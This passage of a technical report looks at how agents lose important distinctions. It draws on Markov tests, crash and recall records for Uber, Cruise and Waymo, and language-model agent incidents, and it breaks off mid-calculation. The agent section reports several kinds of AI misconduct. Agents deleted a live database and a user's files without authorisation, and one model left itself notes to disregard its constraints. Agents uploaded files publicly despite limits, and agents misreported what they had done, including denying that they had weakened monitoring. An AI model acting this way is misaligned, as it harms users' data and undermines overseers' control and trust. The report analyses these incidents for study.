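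Sometimes no fixed amount of history is enough to satisfy the Markov property. In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 70% of the time. Every extra sound adds a little information. In simulations with histories of up to ten steps and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost all settings. Adding the tiger's true location to the records lowered the rejection rate to about 10%.

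The test assumes that the agent chose its actions using only the current recorded state. An agent with its own memory breaks this assumption unless the log includes that memory.

Such tests can easily go wrong, as a simpler score shows. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, then measures how much two earlier steps reduce the remaining error. On a pole-balancing task, the score was 0.00 with full observations and 0.42 with the velocities hidden. Hiding the velocities cut the agent's reward from 500 to 43, but the reward returned to 500 when the agent also received its two previous observations.

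But the 0.42 came from the log of a trained agent. With an agent that moved at random, the score was 0.002, although the same velocities were missing. Mysore also added noise that carried over from one step to the next, in 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The score should have risen as more of the noise carried over, but it rose in seven combinations, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore's explanation is that the first-stage model sometimes fits the noise and leaves nothing for the second stage to find.

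Another approach compares two estimates of the same action values that rely to different degrees on the assumption that the observations are Markov. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) shows that the estimates agree when the agent observes the full state and can differ when it doesn't. They may also agree under some policies when part of the state is hidden, but a small random change to the policy will then almost surely make them differ.

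### Certifying that a representation is good enough

Passing a Markov test doesn't show that an agent's representation is adequate. Suppose officers appear at green lights independently at random. Past lights then contain no information about the next officer, so a log of lights and actions can be Markov even though the lights-only car drives past every officer. An adequate representation can also fail the test. In the earlier roadworks example, history may help to predict which street comes next, but merging the two kinds of day doesn't reduce the reward.

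Huang studies how an agent could certify adequacy itself, meaning that the best policy using its representation has the same expected loss as the best policy using the full history. The agent has a finite list of environments it might be in. For each one, it knows whether the representation is adequate, how likely each observation is after each action, and the loss from each action. It doesn't know which environment it is in, and it never observes its losses. It keeps acting until it can answer "adequate" or "inadequate" with an error probability of at most δ.

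When δ is small, the minimum task loss needed to obtain a certificate is about C × ln(1/δ), where C depends on the loss from each action and how well the actions separate environments with different answers. A worked example with four environments also gives an idea of the amount of data needed. In one of these environments, where the representation is adequate, ordinary work incurs a loss of only 0.05 per round but reveals almost nothing about which environment is real, while an audit incurs a loss of 1 and reveals far more. For δ = 0.01, the formula implies either about 4,400 rounds of ordinary work, with a total loss of about 220, or about three audits, with a total loss of about 3. In simulation, Huang's strategy incurred a loss of 5.4 at this error level, about twice what the formula gives, because the formula is accurate only for much smaller δ.

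The result that this cost is achievable assumes that, for any two environments on the list, some action can distinguish them, and that every observation is possible in every listed environment. The certificate also covers only the listed environments. If none of them includes officers, the agent may certify a representation that tracks only the lights and then drive at an officer.

Sometimes no test on an agent's records can beat guessing. For example, two cities might have identical lights and equally many officers, but in the first the officers are directing traffic and in the second they are waiting for a bus. A log of only the lights and the car's actions looks the same in both cities, but the lights-only partition is adequate only in the second. If the two cities are equally likely, any rule for telling them apart from the log is wrong half the time. Huang proves this for any two cases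 that produce identical records but require different answers. Recording losses can help if the log also shows the losses that other actions would have produced.

### What a log can miss

Even if a log would record any officer present, the agent may never have met one, as in the earlier example of a test drive past 1,000 green lights. If a contingency has probability p of occurring on each visit, independently of other visits, the chance that it never occurs in n visits is (1 − p)ⁿ.

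Suppose the log has n visits and no cases. The 95% upper bound on the true rate p is the value at which an empty log would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Logged visits | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 contingency | Upper bound on the rate if the log has no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

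After 1,000 clean visits, officers could still be signalling at 0.3% of green lights, which at the earlier rewards would reduce the lights-only car's reward by an average of 0.15 per light. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean visits. These figures also assume that visits are independent and that conditions stay the same. A thousand weekday-morning trips through one quiet junction don't establish the same limit for a Saturday with a football crowd.

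Justifying a split takes more data than observing a single case. If a contingency occurs on 1 in 1,000 visits, the log needs about 9,200 visits for a 95% chance of containing at least five cases. Five may be enough if the car fails every time the contingency occurs and hardly ever fails otherwise. For a difference as small as 12% versus 6%, the earlier test used 500 visits on each side. Collecting 500 cases of the contingency would take about half a million visits.

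More visits don't help if the log never recorded the relevant variable, because no test can split on it. A recorded variable can sometimes stand in for it. If officers usually work a whole street at a time, a failure at one junction may predict a failure at the next, and a test could detect that pattern without any record of officers. If they appear independently at random, nothing in the log will distinguish the resulting failures from the successes. Someone could later label the officers from saved raw camera footage, but not from a log that stores only the software's list of vehicles and lights.

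## Evidence from driverless cars on the road

Companies rarely publish their driverless cars' logs, so outsiders learn about the cars' mistakes mainly from official crash reports and recall reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates some crashes and publishes long reports on them. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. For driverless cars, the recall is usually a software update.

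Both kinds of document give dates, places and numbers of vehicles, and an NTSB report can describe a crash in steps of a tenth of a second. They contain much less about how the software works internally, and no probes or interventions. The company also writes its own recall report. In all five Waymo reports discussed here, the box for the cause of the defect is empty or marked "not reported", so readers have to work out the cause from the descriptions of the defect and the repair.

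The cars also differ from the Atari agents, each of which was mostly a single trained network. A driverless car combines learned parts with categories and rules that engineers wrote, so it can lose a distinction because training never rewarded that distinction or because the engineers left it out. In each part of the software, a distinction can fail in the same four places. If the part that recognises objects doesn't encode a raised arm, the part that plans the route receives no information about the arm.

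### Uber, 2018: a pedestrian classed as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other"

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a place without a crosswalk. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

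Uber's software put every object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object changed class, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

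The woman changed class many times:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
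| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so she was in the input, but the software did not keep track of her steady movement across the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her past movement and represented her the same way as a stationary object. Even when a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. This is a case of "not encoded", and much of the fault lies in rules that engineers wrote.

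The NTSB attributes the software's failure to class her as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk and a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In the same report, however, the NTSB writes that the software could predict a crossing path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classing that person as a pedestrian. So the designers had made some allowance for jaywalkers, and it remains unclear why the software never classed her as a pedestrian.

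Even a late prediction would have helped if it had been correct. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by 5 m/s² every second. Within these limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, the distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the software had predicted 2.5 seconds before the impact that the pedestrian would keep walking, the car could have stopped in time, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had designed it to do so to protect against false alarms. The car was going at 39 mph when it hit her.

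The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

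Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes. This fix restores the lost distinction even if the software still can't classify the object correctly. Before the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Either they had rarely encountered someone crossing like this, or the software had handled such cases wrongly before without serious consequences.

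### Cruise, 2023: a frontal impact taken for a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the car selected this manoeuvre. After a collision, part of the software determines whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic, based on who else was involved, how severe the collision seems and where the impact was, for example at the front or the side. In this case the software wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. The software therefore did not account for a pedestrian lying in front of the car.

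Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the other car and the pedestrian could lead to a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and from then on identifies her only intermittently |
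| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something is occupying the road ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software lost at least two distinctions in this case. Before the impact, it predicted where each road user would go but did not allow for one hitting another. After the impact, it did not represent a person under the car. Part of the information was missing from the input because the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, had a poor view of the area right next to the vehicle. But a camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them,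 so "not encoded" fits the dragging better than "not in the input". According to Koopman, a map error also contributed to the decision to move.

Cruise described the car's response more favorably than this timeline suggests, writing in its filing that the car "braked aggressively" but still made contact. By Koopman's figures, the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her, and it braked hard afterwards. He also reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an event as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A team that considers a situation unrealistic is unlikely to include it in a list of states to test.

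All 950 units had the same software. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule for empty logs given earlier, a company would need 30 million to 300 million miles without a case to rule out such rates at the 95% level. Cruise made its estimate after the crash, once it knew what to look for, by searching old driving data and running simulations. It paused its driverless service and changed the software. According to its filing, the updated car would have stayed where it was.

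### What Waymo gives as causes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind in that lane touched the pickup, and several minutes later a second Waymo car did too.

The stated defect is a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. The software could hardly have predicted the pickup's motion without detecting it, so the pickup was probably in the input. "Not encoded" is the most likely reading, with the software treating a vehicle towed at an angle like one in a more ordinary position, though Waymo doesn't specify which position. Two cars with the same software made the same mistake with the same truck, so a passing sensor fault is an unlikely explanation.

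Crashes into chains and gates are harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes a series of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded. The failure could therefore have occurred at any of the four places. The sensors might have missed a thin chain, the software might have detected it but classed it as harmless, or it might have recognised a barrier and driven on. Waymo describes the repair only as a new software release, which doesn't help identify the failure.

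The school bus recall is the clearest example of software making a distinction but giving more weight to something else. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then sometimes drove on too early. Waymo had designed the software to clear the way for vehicles with priority, and the software had determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another such vehicle. A car that had already stopped for the bus must have detected it, encoded it and used that information to stop.

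An earlier step also went wrong. The rule about clearing the way already existed, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes judged that the car was blocking a priority vehicle when it should have stayed stopped. Waymo's repair prevents the software from ranking "get out of the way" above "stay stopped for the bus". It also includes unspecified "enhancements" around school buses, so it isn't clear whether the predictions improved. Because of the August release, a car that passed a school bus test in July 2025 could have failed the same test in September, even though nobody had changed the rule about school buses.

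Flooded roads are a similar case, but the cause is less certain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and carried on. The slowing suggests that the software used the information about the water. The filing is consistent with two explanations. The software may have given more weight to keeping up with traffic on a fast road than to the danger. Or it may have put all water on the road in one group, with "slow down" as the usual action, and so failed to separate water that a car can cross from water that it can't.

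Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April, an incident that isn't in the filing. Waymo's interim remedy used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. These measures make the dangerous state rarer but don't teach the car to recognise it. NHTSA wrote in a letter about the recall that the final remedy was still being developed.

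Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the company's cars drove at speed into construction zones on freeways. The cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first reason suggests that the software encoded the construction zone but gave other hazards more weight, and the second suggests that it never encoded the zone.

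According to the filing, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so it is unlikely that the signs were recognised but outweighed. They could have been missing from the input, or present but not encoded. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo repeats the "and/or" in its explanation for these cars, so the cause remains unclear. The repair addresses both possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car down when it may be in a construction zone.

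### Repairs followed by more incidents

If a repair works, that is some evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Two of Waymo's repairs did not end the problem.

Waymo finished updating how its cars handle school buses in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the recorded incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district of Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six more. In one Austin case, described in a letter that GovTech quotes, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

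The inquiry is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside Waymo can yet say whether the old fault remained. The cars may still have prioritised the two duties wrongly in some circumstances, or a different fault, such as failure to detect the stop arm, may have produced the same behaviour.

The construction zones followed a similar course. After the events in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars noticed and responded to closures. After the Bay Area events a month later, it restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed service. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

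The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It may have treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle, which cars usually overtake. Or it may have classified the vehicle as a police car but not represented that it was controlling the traffic. No published document gives the cause.

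The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In a statement to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. It pointed out that the new incidents came after the corrective measures for the 18 May incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company stressed that the incident near Burlingame involved no injuries or collisions and said it was working with the state to resume service. Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

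On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall because its cars may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This description does not identify the cause, and Waymo was still working on a repair.

After the June recall, Koopman had already asked in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* whether such fixes are hard to get right because Waymo has moved to end-to-end machine learning. In an end-to-end system, training adjusts the whole path from the sensors to the driving decisions. Engineers may then find no separate category for construction zones to correct, whereas Uber's engineers could change a rule about tracking history. The idea is plausible, and it resembles what happened in Go, where training against known attacks left the programs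 open to new versions of them. But Waymo's filings don't contain the information needed to tell whether it is correct.

### An officer who disappears from view

Unlike the lights-only car, Waymo's cars respond to police officers at green lights. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces an official record of a crash in Los Angeles in January 2026. A Waymo car approaching a green light slowed down for a uniformed officer standing partly in the road and directing traffic. A collision involving an SUV followed, with no reported injuries. The car distinguished a green light with an officer present from a green light without one, whatever caused the collision.

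The second recall of November 2026 concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

This closely resembles the earlier example of the lorry that hides an officer. While she was visible, the distinction was in the input, and the car encoded and used it. Once something hid her, the current camera images no longer contained the distinction, and only a memory of the previous few seconds could have preserved it. The software may have had no such memory, dropped the officer from it too soon, or kept her in memory but given more weight to what was visible at that moment. The published accounts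 don't show which of these happened, but Waymo could investigate by measuring the behavioural distance described earlier.

Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The update's success will depend partly on how general it is. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that has learned to remember officers may still have no suitable group for a passer-by who stops traffic after a crash.

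### A blackout that the cars had a rule for

In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. At first glance, this looked like a typical unmodelled contingency, as if nobody had thought of an unlit traffic light.

The cars did have a group for dark traffic signals. According to Waymo, they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage. But cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm a decision before proceeding. During the outage, so many requests arrived at once that staff couldn't keep up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

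A test with one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong, because the car detected the dark signal, distinguished it from a red one and identified the right action. Its behaviour could still count as a merge in a strict sense. The full state includes how many other cars are waiting for an answer, and a car that asks for confirmation regardless of the queue treats a single broken signal and a citywide blackout as the same situation. But Waymo could fix this with more staff or fewer requests, without changing how the cars perceive junctions. Several cars stopped at a dark signal are therefore poor evidence of a fault in what the cars can recognise.

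### The overall crash record

Potter reports that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that the cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. These are the company's own comparisons, but they cover a lot of driving, since Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to GovTech.

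A good crash record doesn't contradict the recalls, since ignoring a rare distinction barely lowers an average score. And most of the events behind Waymo's recent recalls don't appear in crash statistics at all. The counts for the first five recalls in this table come from Waymo's filings, and Rivers and Claims Journal report those for November 2026:

| Recall | Vehicles | Events | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
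| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | 2 | 2, no injuries |
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 | 16, no injuries |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | none |
| Standing water, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | none listed |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | none listed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | none |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | at least 1 | 1 |

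The number of vehicles in a filing is a poor measure of how serious a fault is. Every car with the affected software counts as defective, so the figures mostly follow the growth of Waymo's fleet. The number of events is a better measure, but it includes only events that somebody noticed and linked to the fault. A car that drives past a school bus, for example, gets a citation only if someone records it. The filings also leave out cases where the cars merged states harmlessly or handled a strange situation well, so nobody can use them to estimate how often driverless cars lose an important distinction.

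NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. An NTSB report as detailed as the one on Uber could show how the software classified the child and when.

A fair comparison with human drivers has to consider each kind of situation separately. People also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often they do so before it decided on the recall. The filing doesn't include those rates, so readers can't tell whether the cars were better or worse than people at this task.

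## Evidence from language-model agents in use

A language-model agent acts mostly on text, so anyone with a complete log can read what the model received before it made a mistake. Outsiders can't do the same for a driverless car after a crash, because they can't see what its software had in memory. The log makes it easy to check the input, which is one of the four places where a distinction can fail. If the text would have been the same whether a database was live or a test copy, the distinction was not in the input.

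### How the harness builds the state

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, point out that the model itself keeps no memory between steps. At every step, the harness has to put together a new prompt, which they write as

prompt = [manual; φ(latest observation, history); available actions].

The manual contains the standing instructions. The latest observation is often a tool's output, such as the result of a database command. The history can be a full record of earlier steps, a summary of them, or notes that the agent saved in a file. The function φ determines how much of this is included in the model's input, so it is a state abstraction as this report uses the term.

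Suppose an agent is updating a web shop's database. At step 3, a tool returns "connected to shop-db (live)". By step 60, the harness has replaced the early steps with the summary "Connected to shop-db. 14 of 20 tables updated." An agent working on a test copy could have the same summary, in which case the harness has merged the live and test states before the model receives its input at step 60.

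*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more written reasoning does not recover information that has already been lost. The agent could query the database again if it has a tool for that, but the summary gives it no reason to.

*The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) describes models that manage their own context instead of leaving this to a separate harness with fixed rules. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat the standard Qwen3-8B by 13 percentage points on a test of remembering long chats. If such a model drops a fact, the failure is due to both the model and the harness.

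Agents can also add to their own later state. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. During training, one model left notes for its later work 27 times, telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. If the harness loads such a note, the next session starts from instructions that no designer wrote.

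### Full histories, summaries and formats

Wong and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only how the prompt presented the state. In the Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves three disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, it must pick up a message on a grid and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Along with the latest observation, the prompt contained either the history of the model's steps or a running summary written by the same model, with a requested limit of 25 tokens.

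These are some of the average scores, where 1 means completing the task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change:

| Model | Hanoi, history | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, history | Messenger, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.25* | 0.20 | 0.35* |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.46 | 0.70* | 0.53 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.81 | 0.98* | 0.09 | 0.00 |
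| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and each score averages only five or ten runs. DeepSeek's 1.00 on Messenger also has a reported standard deviation of 0.17, which is impossible for scores that can't exceed 1.

In Hanoi, the best move depends only on where the disks are now, so a summary can safely discard the earlier moves. Messenger requires more detail, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby without giving their distances. Wong and colleagues cite this as an example of a bad summary, yet the model scored higher with summaries than without. The latest observation still listed the current distances, which may be why the omission did little harm.

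Some summaries were false rather than incomplete. Weaker models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, then treated the task as finished and stopped.

To separate bad summaries from bad use of good ones, Wong and colleagues gave three models the true position of the disks, taken directly from the simulator. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35 with the history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the true state. In the same conditions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.15, 0.23 and 0.27, while LLaVA-Phi3 scored 0.20, 0.16 and 0. They attribute the gap between the summary and true-state scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama to errors in the summaries. That gap is small. For DeepSeek-R1 it is 0.08, less than the difference between its history scores in the main experiment (0.46) and in this one (0.35). A larger shortfall remained even when the model had the true state, and the harness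 can't be responsible for that.

The format of a state description can affect performance even when no information is lost. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 in Tower of Hanoi when sentences described the disks, 0.27 when a dictionary listed the disks on each peg, and 0.22 when the prompt used a grid of numbers. The grid used −1 for an empty slot, and some models treated the −1 as a disk. No format was best for every model, but plain sentences were the most reliable.

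In another task, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had to find and pick up an object. It scored 0.24 with a summary alone, 0.68 when it also drew a map in text before acting, and 0.16 when the simulator supplied a correct map. Mouseli and Moayedi's file agent similarly gained less from a correct table of locks than from its own written reasoning. Putting a fact in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

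### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, a ban on any changes, but the agent then deleted the database that held the app's live data. SFist (2025) reports that the agent afterwards wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

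One distinction that matters here is between a freeze and normal work. Lemkin had told the agent to observe a freeze, so the instruction was in the conversation at some point. But according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had been working with the agent for nine days, and the published accounts don't include the prompt from the step where the agent deleted the data. The harness may have dropped the instruction by then, or the agent may have had it and acted anyway.

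The other distinction is between live and test data. LatestLY reproduces a post by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases. The lack of separation may have kept the agent from telling which data were live, or it may only have made a reckless command more damaging. The change protects the data in both cases, so its success wouldn't show which explanation is right.

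### Deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes a case from the company's own use of the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorised the agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

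The agent can hardly have confused the machines, because it went looking for substitutes after failing to find the ones the user had named. A better candidate for the merge is permission. OpenAI writes that such behaviour generally comes from overeagerness and from assuming that actions are allowed unless the user clearly prohibits them. That amounts to a coarser partition than users would expect:

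| User's instructions about an action | What a user would expect | What the agent apparently does |
|---|---|---|
| authorised | go ahead | go ahead |
| not mentioned | ask first | go ahead |
| prohibited | don't do it | don't do it |

But the agent may distinguish all three cases and give more weight to finishing the job. OpenAI observed that the effects can be stronger when the standing instructions emphasise persistence. This favours the "outweighed" explanation, since such instructions shouldn't matter much to an agent that can't tell the first two rows apart. The evidence is limited because OpenAI published its monitoring system's summary, not the transcript.

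After the release, several developers reported that Sol had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that in the most common pattern, the model tried to point $HOME, the variable that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A command to delete $HOME looks the same whichever folder the variable refers to, so if the redefinition had failed without an error message, the agent would have had to print the variable's value to find out. Sottiaux doesn't explain how the mistake happened, but his description fits better with an agent that lost track of which folder it was deleting than with one that knew and didn't care.

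Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he had not asked for. Such tests often wipe a database, which is fine on a test copy. The case looks like aliasing between live and test databases, but it is unclear from the reports whether anything in the prompt identified the database as live. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, notes that nobody had confirmed that a single flaw caused the different deletions.

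Vaughan adds that in every reported deletion, the agent had full access and no sandbox to limit which files it could change. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and steered users towards safer settings. Like Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads, these settings don't teach the agent to recognise the danger.

### When the prompt settles part of the question

Two of OpenAI's other accounts include more detail about the instructions. In one incident that Forlini describes, the task instructions limited several agents to local files. The agents couldn't open one another's local files, so they uploaded the files to public websites. If this account is complete, the limit was in the agents' input, and they either failed to apply it to uploads or gave it less weight than the task.

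The other account has the opposite fault, because the testers had a clear boundary in mind but the prompt didn't state it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, authorised agents to attack a simulated network and nothing outside it. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. UK AISI names this omission as a possible contributing cause. The agent might still have inferred the boundary from the task, as a careful person would.

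METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that scores each incident partly by how far the agent *knowingly* exceeded its scope. Investigators can't judge what an agent knew with much confidence from a news story, so they need more detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which information developers should keep and give to investigators on request. For finding merged states, the most useful information is the exact prompt at the step where the agent went wrong and any reasoning it wrote before acting.

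### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Lemkin asked the Replit agent why it had deleted the data. According to Tom's Hardware, it replied that it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". The agent gave these answers after the deletion, so they don't establish that it knew about the freeze when it acted.

But a language model writes such an answer after the event, from whatever is then in its prompt. That prompt includes the user's complaint, which may mention the freeze even if the earlier prompt didn't, so the model can produce a fitting explanation without any record of what led to the deletion. Mouseli and Moayedi also found, by patching activations, that a model's written answers and its actions can depend on different activations.

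The same agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he then found that restoring it worked. The Stack criticised him for accepting the model's statement. An agent can also wrongly deny its own actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent denied having weakened a monitoring system.

An agent's account is more useful when it points to something in the log. Willison (2025) quotes Claude, Anthropic's model, explaining how a coding agent had deleted most of a user's Mac. Anyone can check in the log that the deletion command listed three project folders followed by "~/", which stands for the entire home folder. Claude also wrote that the agent had included "~/" accidentally, which the command alone doesn't show.

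### Changing one fact and counting

Testers can get better evidence by running the same task many times in two versions that differ in a single fact. Suppose the task is to repair a failed database update, and the quickest repair is to wipe the database and rebuild it. In one version, a tool's output includes "environment: test", and in the other it includes "environment: live". Both versions actually use a copy of the database, which the tester restores after each run, so no real data are at risk.

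These counts are invented, with 100 runs of each version for three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Wipes when labelled "test" | Wipes when labelled "live" | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 27 | 0.5 |
| B | 30 | 12 | 3.1 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 5.9 |

The z-scores come from the same calculation as for the lorry log. For agent B, the gap between the two rates is 0.18 and the overall rate is 0.21, so

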